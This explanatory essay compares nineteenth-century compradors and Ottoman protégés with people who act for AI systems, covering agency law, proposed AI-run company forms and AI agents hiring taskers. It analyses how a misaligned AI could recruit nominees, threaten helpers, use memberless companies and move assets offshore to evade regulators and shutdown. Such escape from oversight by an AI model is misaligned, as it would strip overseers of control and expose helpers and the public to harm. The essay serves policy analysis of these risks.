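# Human intermediaries for AI systems, compared with compradors and protégés

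## Compradors, protégés and people who act for AI systems

A human intermediary for an AI system is a person who acts for that system towards other people, institutions or the physical world. AI systems need such people because software is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, make contracts, sue or be sued. Most of it also has no body, and strangers have little reason to believe what it says. An intermediary can sign a lease, carry a parcel or vouch for a supplier on the system's behalf.

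Similar arrangements existed before AI. Foreign firms in nineteenth-century China worked through compradors, Chinese managers who ran a firm's local business, hired its Chinese staff and guaranteed its dealings with Chinese merchants. In the Ottoman Empire, European embassies extended some of their own nationals' legal and tax privileges to local subjects, known as protégés. Both groups worked with or under foreigners while remaining subjects of the local ruler.

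Researchers who study AI risk think a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might try to gain control that humans could not take back. They call this outcome AI takeover. While such an AI still needed people to sign documents, carry things and vouch for it, it would have to find and keep helpers, as foreign firms had to find and keep compradors.

### One cargo, from ship to buyer

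The word comprador comes from the Portuguese for "buyer". According to the encyclopedia article *Compradorial System*, the institution dates from the late Ming dynasty, which fell in 1644, and rose to prominence in the early 1800s. At that time, the Qing government confined Western sea trade to Canton and to the Cohong, a guild of licensed Chinese merchants. A comprador was then a kind of government-licensed house steward who tested silver, kept a foreign merchant house's internal accounts and hired its cooks and porters. The Cohong's monopoly ended in 1842 after the first Opium War, and the peace treaty opened more cities, known as treaty ports, to foreign merchants. Compradors became private employees of the foreign firms and replaced the guild merchants as the main link between Western and Chinese traders.

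Foreign firms were free to trade but still found it difficult, because few of their partners spoke Chinese and the currencies, weights, measures and commercial customs were unfamiliar. A composite example of how the comprador dealt with these problems is a British firm in Shanghai in the 1860s, awaiting a shipload of cotton cloth from Lancashire.

The comprador started looking for buyers before the ship docked. He knew which dealers handled cloth and roughly what they would pay, and he advised the firm's partner on the price to ask. When the cargo arrived, he supplied porters, watchmen and clerks he had recruited, often from his own family or home district, and he answered to the firm for their conduct. He then took samples to the dealers, bargained with them in Chinese and in local units, and translated the result for a partner who might never meet the buyer.

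Dealers often wanted time to pay, so someone had to judge their credit. The comprador could read a dealer's account books and pick up gossip about his debts, which the foreign partner could not do. He also guaranteed the payment, so he bore the loss if the dealer defaulted.

Payment came in silver, as ingots that varied in weight and purity and foreign coins of uneven quality. A specialist, the shroff, weighed and tested the metal. One schedule of merchants' charges listed a fee of 0.1 percent for this, on top of the firm's commission. The comprador entered the sale in his accounts and gave the partner a figure.

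The firm supplied the goods, capital and shipping, and the comprador handled nearly everything between the wharf and the buyer's shop. According to *Compradorial System*, some Western company officials hardly knew how their own businesses in China ran below the top level. Firms hired compradors mainly for the customers they brought, and competed for the best compradors. They also kept in close touch with compradors who left to trade independently, because these men could still help them reach more buyers. Firms became less dependent on compradors only after 1900, as foreign merchants came to know the country better.

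### What a berat gave its holder

The protégé's position grew out of a diplomatic privilege. From the fifteenth century, Ottoman sultans issued capitulations, which let the merchants of a European country live and trade in the empire under their own consuls, free of several taxes that Ottoman subjects paid. Embassies and consulates needed interpreters, or dragomans, and the sultan extended many of these privileges to the dragomans too. Each dragoman held a berat, a certificate in the sultan's name.

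*The Sultan's Entrepreneurs, the Entrepreneurs' Sultan* (Kaymakcı, 2013) describes how ambassadors in the eighteenth century sold these dragoman posts to non-Muslim merchants who had no intention of interpreting. The Porte, as Europeans called the Ottoman government, had made this possible by allotting each embassy a limited number of berats according to its political weight. Each berat came with two further certificates for the dragoman's servants, which ambassadors sold separately.

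The berat gave a merchant legal choices that his neighbours lacked. Under its terms, only the sultan's court in Istanbul could hear his legal disputes, so an opponent in Aleppo or Salonica had to make a long and costly journey to press a claim. Europeans in the region also followed the rule that a plaintiff sues in the defendant's court, so another European with a complaint against the protégé had to bring it to the protégé's own consul. Yet the protégé remained the sultan's subject and could go to the ordinary Islamic judge when that suited him better. One British dragoman, for example, escaped from the British consul's prison and gave himself up to the Ottoman judge.

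Scholars disagree about how valuable access to the consuls was. The economist Timur Kuran holds that European law offered better tools for large and lasting businesses than Islamic law did, and that Christians and Jews in the empire prospered because foreign protection let them use those tools. The historian Maurits van den Boogert, who studied the consular records, found little sign of this. As Kaymakcı recounts, an eighteenth-century consular "court" was a hearing at the consul's house without proper lawyers, and the consul mostly followed local commercial custom. Few of the disputes involved the complex companies for which European law might have mattered.

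Van den Boogert's argument is more convincing, because a different advantage explains the demand for berats without assuming that they gave access to superior law. Artunç (2015), in *The Price of Legal Institutions*, found that merchants acquired berats from several embassies and moved between courts strategically. On this reading, the merchant was buying the option to switch. In a dispute he could threaten to take the case to whichever court favoured him, and a trading partner without a berat could not make the same threat. By the early 1800s berat holders had driven other groups out of the trade between Europe and the empire.

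Taxes mattered too, though Artunç calculated that buyers paid much more for a berat than its tax exemptions were worth. The holder escaped the poll tax on non-Muslims, a butchers' tax and other customary levies, and had better terms at the customs house. The customs terms are clearest in the berats that the Porte, imitating the scheme, began issuing directly to non-Muslim merchants in 1802 to win them back from the embassies. One from 1834 that Kaymakcı examined set the duty on European goods by the tariff list of the country they came from, and on goods from Iran and India at three per cent. Once the merchant had paid and received his receipt, customs officers could not lawfully charge him again.

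The third benefit was safety from the merchant's own government. A berat lifted restrictions on dress, food, drink and travel, and consuls used it to claim authority over the holder's estate after his death. According to the Porte's founding document for its 1802 scheme, merchants sought foreign protection because they wanted to trade in freedom and security and feared that the state would seize their estates when they died. This is good evidence, because a government has little motive to invent such a fear of itself. The new berats forbade these seizures and allowed only an officer appointed by the merchants' own minister to bring a holder before a court.

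The foreign side earned money from protégés. When the buyer of a berat lived outside Istanbul, the ambassador and the local consul seem to have shared the profit from the sale. Protégés also paid consular duties on their cargoes. Dutch protégés paid more than Dutch merchants did, and Dutch officials defended this difference. In 1774 an Amsterdam firm asked that its Greek representative, Demetrio Fronimo, be given the rights of a Dutch merchant. The Dutch chargé d'affaires in Istanbul objected, although he had himself sold Fronimo a berat that described him as an interpreter. The request failed, and Fronimo went on trading as a protégé.

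The system stayed fairly small, and the Porte always kept some control over it. An Ottoman survey of 1793–94 counted 247 berat holders. According to Çakılcı (2022), officials who inspected Salonica in 1806 reviewed 27 dragomans and 48 servants attached to eleven consulates. They found that 35 of these 75 people had died or left the city, and 22 others agreed to become ordinary non-Muslim subjects again. The Porte could also cancel an individual berat for misconduct, as it did with Jirjis A'ida, a dragoman of the English consulate in Aleppo charged with corruption.

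### Informal empire

Historians use the term informal empire for control over a country through trade, debt and privilege, without formal rule. Qing China and the late Ottoman Empire are the usual examples. Both kept their own rulers, while foreigners lived and traded there on terms that local officials could not freely change.

People have long disagreed about how much compradors were to blame for foreign power in China. Critics in the 1920s called them the running dogs of imperialism, and later writers applied the word "comprador" to collaborators with foreign interests in Africa and Latin America. *Compradorial System* sets out the Marxist argument that foreigners used compradors to get inside Chinese guilds and commercial houses, press the Qing government into Western-style enterprises and finally control most of the country's largest industries and its shipping. Historians who think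 that foreign trade helped China see compradors as the first Chinese to invest in modern enterprises. They add that compradors became rivals of the firms that had trained them and so held foreign business back. Zheng Guanying, for example, worked for the British firm Butterfield and Swire, became a prominent merchant in his own right, and then urged China to wage commercial warfare.

Neither version makes compradors the origin of foreign power. Britain won the first treaty ports by war, and the second Opium War (1856–1860) opened more. Compradors then made the ports profitable. They enlarged an advantage that the navy had already secured, so the Chinese case is limited evidence about an outsider that starts with no force of its own.

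### Whose interests the intermediary serves

The principal is the party an intermediary acts for. The comprador's principal was the foreign firm. When a person acts for an AI system, the principal depends on what the system is doing, and there are three main possibilities.

An AI agent, software that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, may act on a user's instructions. Suppose a user wants photographs of a house in another city. The agent posts the job on an online platform, picks a tasker (a person hired for a single job) and pays from the user's account. The user is the principal, and the agent's position is much like a comprador's, because it finds the people, agrees the price, checks the work and reports to someone who may know little about how the job was done.

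An AI agent may instead run a business for an owner, who gives it a budget and a purpose such as profit. It may order stock, set prices and direct staff for months, with far more discretion than a single errand requires. But the owner still holds the lease and the bank account, owes the debts and keeps the profits. An employee who thinks the AI's order is absurd can call the owner, who can switch the software off.

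A misaligned AI that recruits people for goals nobody gave it has no such person above it. The goals might be a by-product of training, which shapes a system's behaviour without letting its developers pick each aim. Its "interests" are the outcomes it steers towards, which its developers and users did not choose and might well oppose, and the word does not imply that it has feelings. This is the only case in which the AI system itself takes the foreign firm's place. The firm profited from what the comprador did, sometimes at the expense of the society he lived in, and a misaligned AI could do the same.

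Users and owners have interests too, and some of these are bad. A swindler can tell an AI agent to hire couriers, and it makes no difference to the victims whether the swindler or the AI thought of the scheme. But the couriers can name the swindler, and the police can arrest him, whereas arresting the owner of a misaligned AI might not change the AI's plans.

Nearly all the evidence on people who work for AI systems comes from AI agents under a user's instructions and from AI-run businesses. It can show whether an AI system is able to find, brief and pay people, and whether people mind taking orders from software. It is much weaker on what they would do if they learned that the system was working against its own developers. But a misaligned AI would probably begin inside a service set up for ordinary purposes, and its first helpers might believe they were working for a normal customer. Those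 helpers should behave much like today's taskers. The history of compradors and protégés is less informative about such helpers, because compradors knew whom they were working for.

### Correspondences

No published work appears to compare compradors or protégés directly with people who act for AI systems. The parallels drawn here are inferences from the economic history of foreign trade in China and the Ottoman Empire and from recent research on AI agents.

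Two of the matches are loose. A protégé got legal standing from the foreign power, whereas an AI system would have to borrow it from a person. A better precedent for that is Jacob de Vogel, a Dutch merchant of Izmir who lent his name to goods that belonged to Ottoman traders so that the lower Dutch duties would apply. A former business partner denounced him in 1775. De Vogel was acting as a nominee, a person who formally holds a position or asset that someone else controls.

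The other difference is enforcement. The foreign firm had a home country beyond the reach of Chinese officials, with consuls and warships to press its claims. AI systems run on computers in places that human governments control. A misaligned AI would have to use payments, promises or threats to hold its helpers to a bargain, unless it could pass its claims off as those of a lawful business. The last column of the table is therefore conjecture.

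| | Comprador | Protégé | Person hired by an AI agent on a user's instructions | Person working in an AI-run business | Helper of a misaligned AI (conjecture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Principal** | Foreign firm | Foreign embassy or consulate, often in name only | The user | The owner | The AI system itself |
| **Service supplied** | Buyers, credit judgement, silver testing, staff, guarantee of payment | Interpreting; more often just the purchase price and consular duties | Single physical or online jobs | Regular work, dealings with suppliers and customers | Signatures, physical work, personal trust, perhaps secrecy |
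| **Reward received** | Salary, commission, openings for his own trade | Choice of courts, lower taxes, safety from seizure | Fee for the job | Wages | Money, promises of protection, or attachment to the system |
| **Who bears the risk** | Comprador and his guarantor, for buyers' defaults and staff misconduct | Protégé, if the Porte cancels the berat | User for the payment; tasker for non-payment or injury | Mainly the owner | The helper, who may face prosecution, and the public |
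| **Who enforces the bargain** | The firm, through the guarantor and with consular backing | Consul and Porte, sometimes against each other | Platform rules and ordinary courts | Ordinary courts, against the owner | No court, if its purpose is known; only further payment or threats |

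## Supplying a legal person: signatures, ownership and liability

Because software is not a legal person, money that an AI agent earns by designing logos belongs to the person or company whose account receives it. A landlord who agrees terms with an AI agent has a tenant only if some person is legally bound by the agreement. The software cannot sue a customer who refuses to pay. Courts have no obvious way to punish it, because it has no money of its own to pay a fine and cannot be imprisoned. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) also start from the fact that no AI system today has legal personhood, and they propose a legal register of AI agents.

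A legal person need not be human. A company can own buildings and sue its debtors because a statute lets people create one by filing a form. No legislature has done the same for software, and company law usually still requires humans to be involved. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being.

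Engineers have built protocols through which an AI agent can prove to another computer which system it is and what it may access. As Blycha and colleagues argue, this proof does not establish who is responsible for the agent's actions or whether anyone validly gave it authority to act.

### When the principal is not a legal person

The law of agency applies when a principal asks a representative to act on its behalf and under its control, and the representative agrees. If the representative signs a lease within its authority and in the principal's name, the lease binds the principal and the landlord. The representative is not a party to the lease, so it owes no rent and has no right to the premises.

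A principal can be a human being or a company, but it must have legal capacity (the ability to hold rights and owe duties), which software lacks. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* summarizes case law, and American courts often follow it. Under the *Restatement*, someone who signs a contract for a principal becomes a party to it personally if they know or have reason to know that the principal does not exist or lacks capacity, unless the other side agrees otherwise.

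An English court reached a similar result in *Kelner v Baxter* (1866). The promoters of a hotel company bought wine on its behalf before it was registered. The company was later registered, but it failed before paying for the wine, which had already been drunk. The court made the promoters pay because, when they signed, the contract could bind no one else.

A person who signs "on behalf of" an AI system is in the same position as the promoters and is personally bound by the contract. A landlord could agree to release the signer, but would then have nobody to collect the rent from. If the signer never mentions the AI, the lease is an ordinary contract in the signer's own name.

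Trust law offers the AI little more. One person can hold money on trust for another, but the beneficiary must normally be someone who can enforce the trust in court. Some jurisdictions also allow trusts for a purpose, such as looking after a pet, and let a court or a named person make sure the trustee carries it out. An AI system that persuaded someone to set up such a trust would still have no rights of its own, and would depend on the enforcer as well as the trustee.

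In the opposite case, where software acts for a human, courts have had little difficulty looking to a legal person rather than the software. Under American statutes on electronic transactions, software can form a contract that binds whoever was using it, even if nobody looked at the order. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements to a customer. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that a company supplying AI screening tools had acted on behalf of the employers who used them.

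When an AI agent follows a user's instructions or runs a business for an owner, the legal arrangement is ordinary, because the user or owner is a principal with full legal capacity. The difficulty arises when an AI system pursues goals nobody gave it, because the person who signs then has no other legal person as principal.

### A shop in Marta's name

In an invented case, an AI system that no longer answers to any owner has found $60,000 of online design work. Marta, who knows what the system is, agrees to front a plant shop for it for $1,000 a month. The clients pay the $60,000 into a bank account in her name. She signs a two-year lease at $3,000 a month and pays a $6,000 deposit. The AI then chooses the stock, sets the prices, writes to suppliers and directs a part-time assistant.

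The shop itself is realistic. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market in San Francisco, where an AI agent called Luna has managed stock, prices and hiring since April 2026 as an experiment.

In its first six months, Marta's shop sells $90,000 worth of plants. It spends $40,000 on stock, $18,000 on rent, $20,000 on wages and $6,000 on Marta's fee, which leaves $6,000. The bank balance is back at $60,000, and the shop owes one supplier $8,000.

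| After six months | Amount | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | $60,000 | Marta's money |
| Deposit | $6,000 | The landlord owes it to Marta if she leaves the shop in good order |
| Rent for the other 18 months | $54,000 | Marta owes it, month by month |
| Supplier's invoice | $8,000 | Marta owes it |

Nothing in the table belongs to the AI. Marta's creditors can seize the balance for debts unrelated to plants, the tax office will assess the profit as her income, and her heirs will inherit the account if she dies. If the police shut down the AI's servers, she still owes the rent until the landlord finds another tenant. If the AI labels a poisonous plant as safe and a child eats it, the family will sue Marta.

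Suppose Marta changes the passwords and keeps both the money and the shop. She has stolen nothing, because the account was hers. She has broken no contract, even if she and the AI wrote one down, because a contract needs two parties and she is the only one. The AI cannot recover the money through a court, but it can stop ordering stock, take its design work elsewhere, offer her more money, threaten to expose something she has done, or look for a replacement.

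Whether she would do this depends partly on the lease. If the landlord finds a new tenant after three months, Marta pays $9,000 in rent and the $8,000 invoice, recovers her deposit and is left with $49,000, compared with the $18,000 she would earn by staying loyal for the rest of the lease. But if the shop stays empty for 18 months, she is left with only $4,000, and loyalty pays better. The debt she took on for the AI gives her some reason to stay loyal, but that reason weakens every month as the lease runs down. A foreign firm in Shanghai could turn to its comprador's guarantor, but the AI has to rely on Marta's financial incentives.

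The legal result reverses if Ben owns the business, put up the money and believes he is using an ordinary AI product, and Marta signs the lease as his representative. Ben then owns the $60,000 and owes the rent. If Marta empties the account, Ben can sue her and the police can charge her with theft. The AI does the same work as before, but courts now protect the money it manages because that money has a lawful owner.

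This suggests that a misaligned AI would get better legal cover from an owner who did not know about its goals than from a helper who did. The drawback is that Ben can sell the stock, spend the balance or switch to a different product whenever he likes.

### Companies with less of a human in them

If Marta forms a limited liability company (LLC) and is its only member, or owner, the company holds the $60,000 and owes the rent. Her own savings are mostly safe unless the landlord makes her guarantee the lease personally. The AI gains much less than she does, because she owns the company and can take the money out once the company has covered its debts.

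Legal scholars have argued for about a decade that an LLC could replace an intermediary like Marta. LLC statutes leave much to the operating agreement, the private document that sets a company's internal rules. Marta would form the company and write an agreement under which it acts as the AI system directs. She would then resign, leaving a company with money, a lease and no members. The software would not be a legal person, but it would control one. Because the company would own the money, it could sue Marta if she took it.

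The founder's resignation is the weak point, because the uniform model statute that many American states follow dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. The statute does not list this among the rules an operating agreement cannot change, so the founder can arguably override it in advance. That argument rests on the wording of statutes and has little case law behind it. John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* arguing that nothing in the law of several states clearly stops an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Government Technology reported that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, doubts that an AI could start an LLC there because the process includes human steps.

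Even if the memberless LLC worked, it would still need people. Banks want a human contact, courts generally expect a company to appear through a lawyer, and a founder has to form the company. The LLC would replace one nominee who controls everything with several professionals who each control a little. That would make theft by a helper harder, but any of these professionals could refuse to continue.

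Arbel and colleagues want a new legal form, the Algorithmic Corporation or A-corp, that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. They start from the difficulty of telling which AI did something. In their opening story, a user asks an AI agent to speed up the home internet connection. The agent launches seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later, when some of those systems no longer exist, the FBI arrives to ask why the house has been using a defence contractor's network.

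Their remedy is a digital certificate unique to each A-corp. The human owner gives it to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AI systems. An action counts as the company's only if it carries the certificate. Because the law would require identifiable human owners, investigators could trace every certified action to a person, who might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The paper compares this to the checks banks make on their customers.

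They also expect the company to discipline the AI. Any AI system needs money and computing power, and under this scheme it would hold them through an A-corp. If the A-corp caused damage and lost a lawsuit, the AI running it would have less to spend on its goals, whatever those are. A careful AI manager would therefore avoid harm and refuse to share the certificate with systems whose goals differ from its own. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), also argues that lawmakers turned to the corporation when businesses had become too sprawling for anyone to name the responsible party.

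In the plant shop, Marta could no longer empty the account by changing a password, because a transfer without the certificate would have no legal effect. If she could take the certificate back at any time, the AI would be nearly as exposed as before. If she could not, the law would have given an AI system secure control of property for the first time. The threat of losing the company would also be weakest against the AI that most needs restraint, since a misaligned AI with stolen money or ten other companies would lose little if it lost one.

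**Argentina's automated companies.** On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would let companies run entirely on AI agents, as part of a replacement for the country's 1972 companies law. President Javier Milei promoted the idea in the *Financial Times* as the "non-human corporation", in which shareholders would be optional. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, found that the bill requires more human involvement than Milei's pitch suggested. Its most autonomous type of company resembles a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a body whose rules run as software on a blockchain. According to legal analyses Stanciuc cites, even this type needs a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation.

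The second role resembles that of the promoters in *Kelner v Baxter*. If Marta promoted such a company and it signed her lease on the day it was formed, she could owe the full two years' rent, $72,000. If it signed a year later, she might owe nothing. The rule protects the earliest creditors best, and an AI willing to wait could keep the company's early obligations small.

Deregulation minister Federico Sturzenegger defended the bill before a Senate committee in June, where the objections concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). By August the Senate had taken the bill up again in committee, where invited specialists disagreed about it, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*. That is the latest reported step, and the bill is not law.

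**Delaware's artificial intelligence company.** Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June 2026, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. The draft matters more than the state's size suggests because more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are registered in Delaware. AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a committee can exempt participants from particular rules. Each test could last up to 24 months.

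An AIC must have exactly one member. Under the general part of the draft, this may be a human or a Delaware company, but during the trial the sandbox rules would allow only companies and other organisations. Humans would still sign the filings under penalty of perjury and act as contacts for the state, and the office that receives court papers must have an individual generally present in business hours. But the person responsible for an AIC in the Delaware trial would be another legal person, whose own owners might be hard to find.

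The member's duties are heavier than those of an ordinary LLC owner:

- It must put in enough cash at the start and keep the company adequately capitalised, which means that assets exceed debts by a minimum set by the Secretary of State.
- It must swear that it can technically terminate the AI agent when the trial ends or the state withdraws permission.
- If the company loses its AI manager, the member must run the business itself until it appoints another, within 30 days.

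In return, the member does not owe the company's debts merely by being its member. This protection fails if the member uses the company for fraud or a wilful breach of the law, or knowingly lets it act outside its stated purpose. It may also fail if the company had too little capital when the harm occurred. The protection is further limited because the member must top up the capital whenever it falls short, and a creditor may go to court to enforce this duty. Read literally, the duty means that a customer who won a $100,000 judgment against a plant shop with $60,000 could demand that the member supply the difference.

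In their public case for the scheme, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write that an AIC could sue and be sued at the AI agent's direction. But under the draft, only the member may start a lawsuit in the company's name. The member owes the company duties of loyalty and care, but if it breaks them, only the member can sue on the company's behalf. A receiver might step in once the company is being wound up. Before that, if the member drained the account down to the legal minimum, an AI manager could do no more about it than the AI in Marta's shop.

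The draft also blocks the use of a memberless LLC. An AIC with no member dissolves, and its operating agreement cannot change that. One AIC cannot own another.

Quinn described the bill as still a draft on 19 November 2026, and Spotlight Delaware expects its introduction in 2027. It would need three-fifths of each house to pass, because it imposes a tax and fees. A sandbox subcommittee of the state's advisory AI commission did much of the preparatory work, and the commission's report, Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025), describes plans to turn the Secretary of State's ideas into draft legislation. The scheme has already drawn opposition. James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The Next Web's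 *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) pointed out that both people who made the public case for the scheme have a stake in it, since Patibanda-Sanchez would be in charge of it and Nay's company is helping to build it.

### Machine corporations and the accountable human

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published the fullest criticism of all these forms in December 2026. According to *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026), they object that these companies, which they call machine corporations or M-corps, would have a corporation's rights without containing anyone a court could send to prison, so the worst penalty would be a fine or dissolution.

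The threat of prison can deter a violation that a fine alone would not. Suppose that breaking a rule would earn a company $500,000, with a one-in-ten chance of a $2 million fine. The expected fine is $200,000, so an M-corp that cares only about money breaks the rule. The manager of a human-run rival also faces a one-in-ten chance of prison and would give up $4 million to avoid it. That raises the rival's expected cost to $600,000, so it obeys. The fine deters an M-corp even less if it has only $100,000, because it cannot pay more than that and its expected loss falls to $10,000.

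This also applies to the A-corp proposal, which relies on an AI's wish to protect the company's assets. That wish deters harm only up to the value of the assets. Delaware's capital requirement would help only if the Secretary of State set the minimum in proportion to the damage a company could do.

Hoel and Aguirre also imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands, which already recognises DAOs, and trading in the United States or the EU. When a regulator moves against one of them, the group files court challenges, shifts that company's assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) is more relaxed about AI-run companies, arguing that the off-switch already exists because a state can at its discretion dissolve a corporation it created. But the software keeps running after the company is dissolved unless someone also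 shuts it down, and it loses little if it has another company ready. Delaware's draft includes a sworn ability to terminate the AI agent, which comes closer to an off-switch because it applies to the software.

Delaware's draft partly answers another of their complaints, which concerns evidence. Prosecutors usually prove a company's guilt through what its employees intended. The evidence of an M-corp's intentions would be in its reasoning logs, which might run to billions of documents, possibly in a form people cannot read. Under the draft, courts would presume that an AI agent intended its actions and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee, and that it knew whatever it could derive from its training. These presumptions would spare claimants much of the search through the logs, at least in claims under the act, but there would still be nobody to imprison.

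At least four American states have adopted a blunter rule that prohibits legal personhood for AI, and the public seems to approve of the principle. In a June 2026 poll cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?*, 77 per cent of registered voters said that humans should always control AI as a tool, and 11 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. Hoel and Aguirre point out that these bans would not stop an M-corp, because it would be an ordinary company run by software. They would not stop Marta either, because she is already a person and lending her name to an AI does not make the AI one.

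California's AB 316 is more useful. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot answer a claim for harm by arguing that the AI caused it on its own. If the family of the poisoned child sued Marta there, she could not blame the labelling software. She might say that the AI used her, not the other way round, but that would be hard to argue with the lease, the account and the profits all in her name. The family would still have to prove the rest of its case, and could collect only from a defendant with money.

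Hoel and Aguirre want the law to require every company to have a named person who actually controls it and answers for its conduct. They also propose a national register that ties each AI agent to a human supervisor, a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read, and international banking standards that could cut M-corps off from banks. Rhee takes a similar position in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, arguing that nothing should run a firm unless courts can hold it to the duties that managers owe. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make part of the opposing case, arguing that letting AI systems own property and make contracts would make conflict with humans less likely.

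The proposal for an accountable human does not yet include a way to stop people from taking money to act as that human, as its authors admit. Marta is such a person. She is identifiable, she answers for the debts, and on paper she controls everything, but she may understand nothing about the business and follow whatever instructions she receives.

Existing controls on nominees would often miss Marta, because investigators are used to looking for a hidden human. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to ask which individual really owns or controls an account. Marta can truthfully answer that she owns it, and no other person controls it through her. A better test would be whether she could explain last month's largest payment, has ever refused an instruction, and could stop the software tonight. A paid stand-in could be coached to explain the payment, but stopping the software is harder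 to fake because an inspector could ask her to do it.

Even a badly enforced rule would raise the price, because someone who risks prison wants more than $1,000 a month. An AI that needed hundreds of companies would have to find hundreds of such people or assign many companies to a few, who would be easier to notice. The police could also question any of them. The requirement would therefore hinder an AI that wanted to operate on a large scale more than one that needed a single shop. Taskers who do a single job for an AI agent face narrower criminal risks.

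### The direction of the loan

An AI system borrows legal status from its helper, whereas a protégé borrowed it from his patron, and this reverses much of the relationship. The protégé held the berat himself and could decide when to rely on it, but the AI can never use Marta's status without her, because only she can sign, sue or withdraw the money. The AI may therefore give all the instructions while she has nearly all the legal power. An ambassador who sold a berat risked some diplomatic trouble but did not sign the merchant's leases, whereas Marta risks her savings, her record and possibly her freedom.

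States also had more control over the legal status lent to Ottoman protégés, because the Porte issued the berats and could limit and count them. Governments can control company registration in much the same way, but they cannot limit how many people are able to lend their names, and almost any adult can sign a lease for an AI system. They have to catch misuse afterwards, as when Jacob de Vogel's name-lending came to light through a former partner's denunciation.

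One advantage of the berat, the choice among courts, might survive the reversal. An AI system with helpers in several countries could place each asset where the law suited it, and an M-corp in the Marshall Islands serves the same purpose. But the AI would need a person there each time it used this choice, and that person could keep the asset for themselves.

The Porte issued its own berats to win merchants back from the embassies, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez make much the same case for Delaware. They argue that if the United States offers no lawful form for companies run by AI, the activity will move offshore and out of any court's reach. A lawful form could also make nominees more conspicuous, because honest businesses would have less reason to hide an AI manager behind a person like Marta. Any business that still did so would deserve a closer look. The form would do little against a misaligned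 AI that used it and worked for a member who had filed every document correctly and believed the company was his.

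## Supplying physical work: people hired by AI agents

The plants in Marta's shop arrive in boxes, and someone has to unpack and water them. Software can't do that, even with a lease or a company charter. Until robots can do such work cheaply, an AI system that needs something moved, photographed or repaired has to hire a person. It can hire someone for a single job through an online marketplace, or direct staff for months if a company agrees to employ them.

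### From search to payment

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents hire people for single jobs. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook 2026) points out that agents can also use older sites such as Fiverr and Upwork if the user gives them a login or a payment card. RentAHuman makes hiring easier because it takes orders directly from software.

A user who wants photographs of a house in another city gives an AI agent an account and some money. The agent connects to the site through its API, which lets other programs send it requests, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to use outside tools. It then searches for people by place, skill and hourly rate. Each profile shows these details and whether the site has verified the person's identity.

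The agent can book one person directly or post the job and wait for applicants. A posting describes the task, the pay and how many people the poster will hire. The agent also specifies the proof required, such as four dated photographs with the house number visible. The platform holds the payment in escrow until the poster approves the work.

The tasker visits the house and uploads the pictures. The agent checks them against its request. If they match, it approves the work and the platform releases the money. The user may not have looked at anything since giving the first instruction. On its front page, *Hire humans for any task*, RentAHuman invites customers to choose the tasker themselves or leave the choice to their AI agent.

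Escrow protects only a tasker whom the poster has formally accepted. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) describe how one of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page. While applying, the researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application, so no payment came due, and the researcher was never paid.

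### The first 303 postings

Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every public posting on the site on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after it opened. Of the 303 postings, 204 came through the ordinary website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. They call the 99 API and MCP postings a lower bound on automation, because a program can also operate a web browser. But 99 may be too high as a count of jobs that AI agents posted on their own initiative, since a person can post through the API with a short script.

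One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. That is far faster than anyone could type them, but a simple script could do it, so the timing does not show that an AI agent was responsible. The content of some postings suggests more strongly that an agent wrote them. An account named after a coding assistant posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a programmer's editing tool. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell, specified the positions of the screws, and said it needed a body. Even in these cases, a person may have told the software what to ask for.

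Taskers had less information than the researchers. The site's data include a field for the type of poster, which was set to "human" for 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 from software channels. Posters could also change their display names, and one MCP account used three different ones.

The median pay was $25 per person, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars. More than a third of the postings paid less than $10. The site advertised physical labour, but the paper counts only 14 postings that required someone to be in a particular place. Most of the others needed a person with a phone, a skill or an online account. In one series, an automated system offered to pay people to ring a public library, ask its opening hours and send the answer straight back to the software.

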